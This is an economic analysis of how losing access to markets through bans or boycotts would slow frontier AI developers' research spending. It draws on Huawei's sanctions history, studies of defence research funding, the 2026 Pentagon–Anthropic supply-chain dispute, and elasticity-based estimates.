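| A country refuses only imported AI | Access, if it moves into that country and may do research there | None of these cases |
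| A country bans AI research but not sales | Freedom to continue elsewhere after a delay | Bitcoin mining in China |
| The home government bans exports | Foreign buyers, if that government lets its people and technology leave | Manus |

A developer can escape a ban on research in one country by moving to another that has enough chips and power and is willing to host it. As more countries with large data centres join the ban, developers have fewer places to go. An agreement between the United States and China that also tracked AI chips would leave very few.

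A developer cannot avoid a boycott by large economies by moving, because a country that refuses all advanced AI will refuse the developer's products wherever it is based. Relocation should therefore add almost nothing to r, the part of the lost revenue that the developer wins back. The developer would have to make up that revenue from buyers in countries that still allow sales.

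## Whether governments and militaries would replace lost customers

Governments are the buyers most likely to replace lost customers. A government that wants AI for its army or intelligence agencies has reason to pay for it even if consumers abroad stop buying it, and it usually cares more about staying ahead of a rival than about making a profit. The US government could also afford it. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $80 billion a year in October 2026. If the company lost a fifth of that, the government could make up the $16 billion with less than 2 percent of its roughly $1 trillion defence budget.

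It is less clear that the government would pay. Even if it did, it might pay too late to prevent cuts, or want narrower research than civilian customers do.

### Huawei after the US restrictions

The Chinese company Huawei kept increasing its research even as its sales fell sharply. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on its export control list, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. In 2020 the department extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Several countries, including Britain and Sweden, also barred Huawei's equipment from their 5G mobile networks.

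Huawei's accounts give these figures, in billions of yuan:

| Year | Revenue | Revenue from China | Research spending | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 372 | 102 | 14% |
| 2019 | 859 | 507 | 132 | 15% |
| 2020 | 891 | 585 | 142 | 16% |
| 2021 | 637 | 413 | 143 | 22% |
| 2022 | 642 | 404 | 162 | 25% |
| 2023 | 704 | 471 | 165 | 23% |
| 2024 | 862 | 615 | 180 | 21% |
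| 2025 | 881 | 616 | 192 | 22% |

Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%* attributes the fall to the loss of advanced chips and Google's Android software. Huawei's research spending rose slightly that year and by 13 percent in 2022. "The harder things get, the more we invest in the future," its chairman wrote in the company's *Annual Report 2021*. Taken at face value, these figures give an elasticity of research spending with respect to revenue of zero or less.

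Chinese customers eventually replaced Huawei's lost foreign sales, but it took about five years. Huawei's sales in China also fell by 29 percent in 2021, because it could not get enough chips for its phones and had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in late 2020. Sales in China did not pass their 2020 level until 2024, after Huawei had found a Chinese manufacturer for its phone chips. By 2025, its yearly revenue from China was about 110 billion yuan higher than in 2019, while its revenue from the rest of the world was about 87 billion yuan lower.

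Huawei paid for research by accepting lower profits. It reported a net profit of 114 billion yuan for 2021, but much of that came from selling Honor, and profit fell to about 36 billion yuan in 2022. In 2024 profit fell by 28 percent although revenue rose by 22 percent, because the company was investing heavily in new technology, according to AP News' *China's telecoms giant Huawei Technologies says its profit fell 28%* (2025). Huawei's employees own its shares, so it has no outside shareholders to object. A publicly traded developer, as Anthropic now is, might find several years of low profits harder to defend.

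Direct government grants to Huawei were small. Its accounts record about 6.5 billion yuan in 2022, equal to 4 percent of its research spending that year. But the state also helped in ways that do not appear as grants, as state-owned phone companies bought Huawei's 5G equipment and local governments put money into factories that make chips for it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Huawei's American rivals, has estimated state funding for the company's chip production at $30 billion.

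A bigger problem with the comparison is that the United States mainly took away Huawei's suppliers. Huawei had to design replacements for American chips and software, so research became more valuable to it even as its revenue fell. An AI developer that lost customers but could still buy chips would not have that reason to do more research.

The restrictions may also have done more harm than the table suggests. Huawei's research spending grew by about 20 percent a year from 2016 to 2019, but by only 6.5 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, when it reached 192 billion yuan (Huawei (2026)). If it had grown by 10 percent a year after 2019, it would have reached about 233 billion yuan, so the actual figure is 18 percent lower. Spending growth would probably have slowed anyway at such a large company, but nobody knows by how much.

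### Whether public money adds to private research

Government money adds less research if companies respond by cutting their own spending. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research and a defence ministry pays it $2 billion to do more. If the developer then cuts its own budget by $2 billion, it does no more research than before. Economists call this crowding out, and they call it crowding in when public money leads companies to spend more of their own.

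It is hard to tell which of these happens, because governments may choose to fund industries that already have promising ideas, or to rescue ones in trouble. Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war*, addressed this by using changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on what companies are researching. They studied industries across OECD countries and individual French firms.

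"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries. The paper predicts the change in each industry's defence research funding by multiplying the change in the country's total by the share that industry usually gets. If aerospace usually gets 40 percent and the total rises by $1 billion, the predicted increase for aerospace is $400 million, even if the government actually gives it more because of a new invention.

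These percentages would mean little for frontier AI, where governments pay for only a small part of the research. Suppose a government funds $1 billion of an industry's research and companies fund $9 billion. A 10 percent increase in public funding costs $100 million and, by this estimate, brings in at least $450 million of private money. If the government funded only $10 million, a 10 percent increase would cost $1 million and could not be expected to bring in $450 million.

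Government research contracts might lead companies to add their own money. In *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, Belenzon and Cioaca (2025) matched $4.2 trillion of US government contracts to publicly traded companies. They argue that companies have reason to spend more on the research than the contract pays, because a research contract often carries an unwritten promise that, if the company does well, the government will buy the resulting product from it without inviting rivals to compete.

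*The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025) gives the example of NASA's Moon landers. In 2021 NASA chose only SpaceX to continue developing a lander, although it had expected to choose two companies. Blue Origin, which had lost, offered to put up to $2 billion of its own money into the work to stay in the competition. NASA did not reply to the offer, but in 2023 it gave Blue Origin a contract worth up to $3.4 billion for a second lander.

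The study covers 4,520 companies between 1980 and 2015. One of its methods compares the budget the White House requests for an agency with the budget Congress grants. When Congress grants more than requested, companies in the industries that usually supply the agency tend to win more research contracts, for reasons that have little to do with their own ideas. Cioaca estimates that an extra $10 million in research contracts led a company to spend $5.3 million more of its own money on research. An earlier version, *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021), put the figure at $4.7 million.

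The same $10 million led to about 3 percent more scientific papers by a company's researchers and 12 percent more renowned scientists on its staff, but had no clear effect on patents. A separate comparison around the end of the Cold War showed the same pattern among companies in industries where research contracts suddenly grew while total sales changed only moderately.

Much of the evidence for the unwritten promise is indirect. In the earlier version, 84 percent of the companies that won a research contract later received at least one supply contract without competing for it, compared with 35 percent of the others. Research contracts from the Army, Navy and Air Force, which award many such supply contracts, led to more scientific papers, while those from DARPA, a defence research agency that buys almost no finished products, did not. These differences fit the idea of an unwritten promise,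 but companies that win research contracts are also larger, and large companies are more likely to win later contracts.

Investors seem to value the promise too. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, measured how share prices responded to news of government research contracts. The average gain to the company was 19 times the most it could earn from the contract itself. The gains were very uneven, and only 7.5 percent of companies ever won a contract in the top quarter by value. But a developer that won such a contract might be able to raise far more from investors than the government paid it.

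Cioaca estimates that $10 of research contracts adds about $15.30 to a company's total research spending. At that rate, a government could restore $10 billion of lost research spending with about $6.5 billion in contracts. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since the companies in the study received an average of less than $12 million a year in research contracts.

The companies in the study also had other customers. Government contracts averaged only 3 percent of contractors' sales, and 23 companies relied on the government for at least half of their sales. A developer that lost a large civilian market might not have the money to add its own share, and could no longer expect to earn it back by selling the same technology to the public.

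The effect also weakened after reforms in the 1980s and 1990s. A 1994 law encouraged agencies to buy commercial products where they could, and the government increasingly separated research contracts from later purchases. AI models are mostly commercial products, and several developers offer similar ones. A developer has less reason to spend its own money on research for the government if a rival can win the order afterwards.

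### How much governments spend on AI

Frontier developers have so far earned little from the US government. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At its October 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in that much from all its customers in less than a day. Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's use of their models for $1, presumably hoping to sell to them at full price later.

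The Pentagon's budget for AI is much larger than these contracts, but most of it doesn't go to frontier developers. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, of which $9.4 billion was for drones and other uncrewed aircraft. For 2027 it requested more than $50 billion for autonomous warfare, again largely for drones and the systems that control them. A drone maker may buy an AI model from a frontier developer, but most of the money pays for airframes, engines and sensors.

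The Chinese government seems to pay for a large share of its country's AI. In 2025 Bank of America estimated that China's capital investment in AI would reach up to $98 billion that year, including $56 billion from the government. That is a lot even by American standards, but it pays for things like data centres and chips, which serve customers as well as research. If customers left, a government that had already paid for the data centres could still let developers use them for research.

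The Gulf states mostly take part as investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's state investment fund has bought shares in Anthropic. OpenAI is also working with Emirati companies on a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. These investors may accept a lower return in exchange for influence or early access to the technology. But if they mainly want a profit, they will value a developer less once it has lost a large market, as any other investor would.

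Governments can also be slow. The Pentagon usually starts preparing a budget more than a year before it can spend the money, and Congress often passes budgets late. Governments move much faster in an emergency. In 2020, the US government committed more than $10 billion to Covid vaccines and treatments within months. A developer with savings as large as Anthropic's could wait a year for government money without stopping its research, although it might cut back if it doubted the money would come.

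### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic lost the US military as a customer because the two disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's commercial sales were growing very quickly at the time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

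In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By then OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

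The contract was small, but the designation threatened Anthropic's other sales. The order extended to contractors that use Claude in the Pentagon's systems, and a contractor may find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of one part of the business. In March, Anthropic executives told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. They had a reason to stress the harm, since they were asking the court to block those actions.

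Anthropic's revenue nevertheless more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. The dispute may still have cost it a lot, since a boom can hide lost sales, as it did for Nvidia. But Anthropic did not need the Pentagon's money to keep spending more on compute.

The courts have reached conflicting conclusions about two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). That case concerned a 2018 law that lets the government exclude risky products from its supply chain. The majority held that the Pentagon had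 ample support for treating Claude as a security risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicted with the California decision (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

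Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had so many other customers. A developer that had lost much of its civilian market would probably accept conditions it now rejects. Government money might then keep its research going but give the military more say over what the research was for.

The dispute also shows that a government can be an unreliable customer. The Pentagon went from demanding new terms to ordering Claude's removal in less than two weeks. Its spending can also fall when threats recede. As the Cold War ended, its purchases shrank by 38 percent between 1988 and 1992, after adjusting for inflation. A developer would therefore be unwise to sign a ten-year contract for compute because of one defence order.

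### General models or narrower systems

The military can get useful AI without funding general research, because much of what it wants is specific, such as software that steers a drone without a radio link or picks out vehicles in satellite pictures. US purchasing rules also favor specific projects, since agencies may sign a research contract only if its main purpose is to acquire something for the government's own use.

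But some of the abilities that matter most to governments come from general models. Mythos 5, which Anthropic's partners used for cybersecurity, was Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. An intelligence agency that wants the best AI for cyberattacks may therefore have to pay for one that is also better at writing software and doing research. Belenzon and Cioaca's results give this some support, since government contracts led companies to publish more science rather than file more patents.

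Governments can get general models cheaply because civilian customers cover most of the cost. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and the government supplies 2 percent of the developer's revenue. If every customer bears a proportional share, the government contributes $200 million. If all the other customers disappeared, it would have to pay the full $10 billion for the same model, or 50 times as much. It might decide that last year's model was good enough and spend a smaller sum on adapting it.

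The government would have less reason to step in if only part of the civilian market closed. If a fifth of the customers left, the rest would still pay for new models, and the government could keep buying those models at a low price. It might not notice that research had slowed, or might not think the difference was worth $16 billion a year. The government is therefore least likely to make up for a moderate loss, even though doing so would cost it the least.

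If a boycott hurt American AI developers much more than Chinese ones, the US government might fear losing its lead and pay to prevent that, perhaps by buying more AI for its own agencies or lending money for data centres. It would have less reason to do so if the boycott hurt both countries' developers equally. Why the market had closed would also matter. A government that had restricted AI because it thought the technology was dangerous would find it awkward to fund the same research in secret, though it might still do so if it believed its rivals were.

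A state that thought superintelligence was close would probably pay almost any price, as the middle-power agreement paper predicts. Otherwise, current spending suggests that governments would replace only a small part of a frontier developer's lost sales in the first year or two. They could replace much more later if they decided the research was essential to their security.

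## An estimate for frontier AI developers

How much losing access to a market would slow a developer's frontier research depends on who pays for that research. Anthropic's customers now cover nearly all of its costs and OpenAI's cover about half, while Google and Meta can pay for AI research with advertising profits.

### Who pays for the research

OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, but journalists have obtained some of its figures. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, quotes revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives revenue and operating losses for two quarters of 2026, and adding the two together gives the costs:

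| Period | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating loss | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1bn | $34.0bn | $20.9bn | 38% |
| April–June 2026 | $6.7bn | $16.8bn | $10.1bn | 40% |
| July–September 2026 | $10.0bn | $20.9bn | $10.9bn | 48% |

The 2026 figures exclude pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026)). OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was much larger, at $60.4 billion, but most of the difference seems to be an accounting effect of the company's rising value, as at Anthropic.

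Investors cover most of the costs that OpenAI's revenue doesn't. If OpenAI had lost a fifth of its third-quarter revenue, or $2 billion, and kept spending as before, its operating loss would have grown by 18 percent. An extra $2 billion every quarter is a lot to ask of investors, though they were already paying for more than half of the company's costs.

Anthropic, by contrast, was paying for its research with money from customers and keeping its investors' money mostly as a reserve for future bills. It earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Before its share sale, it had raised a total of $141.1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). It still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so on balance it had spent little of its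 investors' money.

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have other businesses to draw on. In their financial years ending between December 2024 and June 2025, they made combined net profits of more than $320 billion. They have since been putting much of their cash into data centres. Early in 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Google $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion, while Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Only part of this spending goes to frontier AI research, because most of the data centres also serve customers and some have nothing to do with frontier AI.

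Part of this money reaches OpenAI and Anthropic and then comes back. About half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, and all three resell its models (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

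If Anthropic lost a large market, these companies would therefore lose some sales, and their shares in Anthropic would lose some value. They might lend Anthropic money to keep a big customer in business, but they would also have less reason to build more data centres.

### Revenue from other countries

About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese news brief on its prospectus (东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026)). OpenAI has published no comparable figure. The larger companies give regional figures in their annual reports, but for all their products together:

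| Company | Period | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2024 | 69% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | about 67% | about 33% |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 51% | 49% |
| Google | 2024 | 49% | 51% |
| Meta | 2024 | just under 40%, including Canada | just over 60% |

The location of OpenAI's users is a poor substitute for the missing data on where its revenue comes from. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, far more than the population of the United States, so many of them live abroad. But most users pay nothing, and more than half of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses. If 80 percent of users lived abroad but each American user brought in six times as much revenue as a foreign one, only 40 percent of revenue would come from abroad. Revenue can even come from a country where a company's main products are blocked. In 2024 Meta earned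 about $18 billion from advertisers in China, where the government blocks Facebook and Instagram.

Anthropic's figure is uncertain too. The company made about 47 percent of its 2025 sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. An American software company may also pay for Claude and use it to serve customers in France, so a French ban on AI services could cost Anthropic revenue that appears to come from the United States. On the other hand, Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies but keeps only part of the money, so losing $1 of that revenue costs it less than $1.

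### Three closures

The formula uses the share of expected revenue that a developer loses (s), the fraction of that loss it recovers from other buyers (r), and the elasticity (e). Of the two independent developers, only Anthropic has a known share of revenue from abroad, so it is the best basis for the estimates.

The EU supplies perhaps 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but this figure is a guess. It assumes that Anthropic's foreign sales, about a third of its revenue, are spread across countries in proportion to their economic output. Anthropic does not sell in China, and the EU produces roughly 30 percent of the world's output outside the United States and China. For the coalition, s is assumed to be 20 percent, which would require its members to supply well over half of Anthropic's foreign revenue. If every foreign market closed, s would be about 33 percent.

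With a loss of 20 percent and no diversion, the calculation is:

revenue left = 1 − 0.20 × (1 − 0) = 0.80

research left at an elasticity of 0.23 = 0.80^0.23 = 0.95

research left at an elasticity of 1 = 0.80^1 = 0.80

research left at an elasticity of 4 = 0.80^4 = 0.41

Research therefore falls by 5, 20 or 59 percent. The same steps give the other rows:

| Market that closes | Part recovered | Fall in research, e = 0.23 | Fall in research, e = 1 | Fall in research, e = 4 |
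|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (10%) | none | 2% | 10% | 34% |
| EU (10%) | half | 1% | 5% | 19% |
| Coalition (20%) | none | 5% | 20% | 59% |
| Coalition (20%) | half | 2% | 10% | 34% |
| All foreign markets (33%) | none | 9% | 33% | 80% |
| All foreign markets (33%) | half | 4% | 17% | 52% |

The last column is not credible for total research, because Acemoglu and Linn's figure of 4 comes from comparing categories of drugs and falls to about 1 for actual sales.

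The low end is harder to rule out. Dubois and colleagues' estimate of 0.23 could even be too high, since it also compares classes of drugs. CBO's forecast for the Inflation Reduction Act implies a value between one third and 1. The lower French estimate of 0.81 already allows for diversion, so it belongs with the rows that assume no diversion.

A range of about 0.2 to 1 therefore seems reasonable for total research, though nobody has estimated it for AI. A value of 0.5, chosen by judgement, gives falls of 5, 11 and 18 percent for the three closures with no diversion.

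An individual developer could respond more strongly than that. A company short of cash might cut research by more than its revenue fell, and a rival with savings might hire the people it let go.

Google and Meta would probably respond less. If a coalition refused to buy AI models but still used Google's search engine and bought its ads, Google would keep most of its cash. It would expect to gain less from better models, but would still want them in order to protect its search business. If companies like these do half of all frontier research and don't react at all, the total would fall by half as much as the table shows. But if the ban covered AI built into search, phones and office software, Google could lose more than Anthropic, since about half of Google's revenue comes from abroad.

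The share of lost revenue that developers recover is also likely to change over time. Half is a reasonable guess while compute is scarce and other customers are waiting for it. Otherwise, half is probably too high, since relocation and government buyers would replace little of the lost revenue at first.

### What the loss means in time

A 20 percent loss sounds large, but a fast-growing company makes it up quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. At that pace, the time to regain the old level is:

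time in quarters = ln(1 / share of revenue left) / ln(1 + quarterly growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a 20 percent loss, this is ln(1 / 0.8) / ln(1.47) ≈ 0.223 / 0.385 ≈ 0.58 of a quarter, or between seven and eight weeks.

However, as long as growth continues at the same pace, the developer's revenue stays 20 percent lower than it would have been without the closure, which puts it seven to eight weeks behind. If revenue falls from 100 to 80, for example, it returns to 100 after about seven and a half weeks, but without the closure it would have reached 125 by then.

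That delay depends heavily on growth:

| Revenue growth | 10% loss | 20% loss | 33% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% a quarter | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 19% a quarter (doubling each year) | 8 weeks | 17 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 5% a quarter | 28 weeks | 59 weeks | 108 weeks |

Anthropic may already be moving down this table. Sacra estimates that the company's annualized revenue grew 23 percent in about three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. At that pace, recovering from a 20 percent loss of revenue would take about 14 weeks. A closure would therefore cause a longer delay if it came after the boom. It might also slow growth if the lost market had been growing faster than the rest.

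If the elasticity is below 1, research would be delayed less than revenue. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 20 percent loss of revenue reduces research spending by 11 percent. If research spending also grows by 47 percent a quarter, that is a delay of a little under four weeks. At an elasticity of 0.23, the delay is less than two weeks.

Progress should be delayed no longer than spending is. If a developer's spending runs eight weeks behind what it had planned, it can run the same experiments eight weeks late. It may do slightly better, because chips improve and other people publish ideas in the meantime. But this assumes that the developer can cut spending smoothly, which its contracts may not allow.

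### Fixed contracts and spare chips

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a week, owes $60 million of that for compute it cannot cancel, and spends the other $40 million on staff and everything else. If it loses $20 million of weekly revenue and cannot raise money, it has to halve its other spending. If it cut research by the same proportion, the elasticity of research spending with respect to revenue would be about 3.

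The same contracts also leave the developer with spare chips. If half its compute had been serving customers and a fifth of those customers leave, a tenth of all its chips become free. Giving those chips to researchers would increase their compute by a fifth. The developer would then have fewer researchers, each with far more compute, and research might slow by much less than half or even speed up for a while.

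A developer that loses a market can sell the spare capacity to waiting customers to recover revenue, or give it to its own researchers, but it cannot use the same chips for both. An estimate that assumes it sells all the spare capacity and also gains a lot of research compute is therefore too optimistic.

For now, Anthropic has more room to adjust than the example suggests. A fifth of its third-quarter revenue was $3.4 billion, and it spent about $5 billion in that quarter on short-term compute. It also has a contract with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, as capefearadvisors notes. Cancelling it would save more than the lost revenue, though only after three months. Anthropic would then have fewer chips to allocate, and research could lose some of them.

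This flexibility will probably shrink. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with long contracts, which cost less. It has $895 billion of commitments, but its customers have signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue.

The $69.8 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027 is about 87 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at October's rate. If revenue stopped growing and then fell by a fifth, the company would bring in $64 billion, which wouldn't cover those commitments, let alone staff pay. It wouldn't run out of money that year, because the share sale brought its savings to roughly $210 billion. But it would have a strong reason to stop signing new contracts, which frontier developers need to train larger models later.

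The closure could therefore have little effect on research in the first year and a much larger effect in the third. The formula does not include timing, so it would average the two.

### AI that works for its developer

The formula also leaves out developers' own use of AI, which they increasingly rely on for research. Sacra mentions a report that Anthropic's team of 15 chip designers uses Claude for engineering and design. A model that makes researchers more productive is worth building even if foreigners never buy it, so developers have a reason to do research regardless of market size.

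AI that can do research also makes spare chips more useful. If a developer dismisses some of its engineers and has chips that nobody has time to use, it can run more AI agents on those chips to replace part of the lost work. In the first months after a closure, this could make the fall in research smaller than the estimate in the table.

Over several years, losing access to large markets could slow research if AI agents do most of it. Progress would then depend more on compute than on staff, and compute is the part of the budget that needs the most outside money. A developer that could order only 80 percent as many chips would have less compute for training and fewer AI agents doing research.

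### The race for a decisive lead

Some developers and investors think that the first company to build much more capable AI will win most of the market or gain a permanent advantage. A developer that believes this will protect its research when revenue falls. OpenAI spends $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, so its current sales don't set its budget. But its investors expect far larger sales later, so this spending isn't good evidence that it ignores the size of the market.

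The effect of rivalry on research spending depends on whether one developer loses a market or all of them do. The June 2026 export order applied only to Anthropic, and any cut in its research would have let OpenAI and Google get ahead. If a coalition refused to buy from any frontier developer, they would all lose revenue at once, and each could spend less without falling behind.

Total research spending could fall further if developers match their rivals' cuts. If two equal developers each cut research by 10 percent because of lost sales, and each also matches half of its rival's total cut, both end up cutting 20 percent, with 10 percentage points due to lost sales and 10 in response to the rival. This requires developers to see their rivals' cuts and trust that they will last. If they keep their budgets secret, each may assume that the others are still spending and keep spending too. Chinese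 developers with state support could also keep spending, which would give American ones a reason not to cut.

The formula's omissions don't all push the estimate the same way, so they give no reason to narrow the range of 0.2 to 1.

### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

Losing access to a market could also reduce research by making investors less willing to fund it. The fall in AI share prices in the autumn of 2026 gives a rough test of this, since investors became more pessimistic even though no market had closed to AI developers.

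On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, November 2026, "AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months..."). Investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction, according to Reuters (November 2026, "Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year"). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., December 2026, "Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...").

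Anthropic responded by selling more shares. On 17 November it planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), which would have raised about $59 billion at the middle of that range. A day later, while the wider market was falling, it sold 956 million at $83 and raised about $79 billion, a third more than planned.

OpenAI had a more direct reason to be cautious. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Yet in November Futurism, which published Landymore's article, ran a headline saying that OpenAI had vowed to build more data centres despite voters' opposition. OpenAI could make that promise without spending anything, and a company that needs new investors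 has good reason to sound confident.

The evidence on cloud companies is indirect. They usually report their spending in late October and late January, so a cut they decided on in November might not appear until January 2027. But on 17 November Nvidia, which sells them many of their AI chips, forecast continued revenue growth for the next quarter. It would have been unlikely to do so if its largest customers had just cancelled orders.

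There is no clear sign that developers or cloud companies cut their plans in the first few weeks, but this is only weak evidence against the funding link. They had already signed contracts for much of the compute, and Anthropic raised its new money from investors who were still eager to buy. Sales were also growing quickly, whereas a closed market would reduce them. Investors who were nervous about AI in general might react much more strongly to a permanent loss of customers.

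The link is also weaker for a company with a very high valuation. Anthropic raised $79 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion by selling about 5.3 percent of the company. If losing access to a market had reduced that valuation by 20 percent, Anthropic could have raised the same amount by selling 6.6 percent. Its existing owners would have kept a slightly smaller share, but its research budget need not have changed. OpenAI has less protection because it doesn't plan to go public until 2027 (Stan) and its operating loss is nearly $11 billion a quarter. If investors refused to cover that loss, OpenAI would have to cut spending even if it kept every customer.
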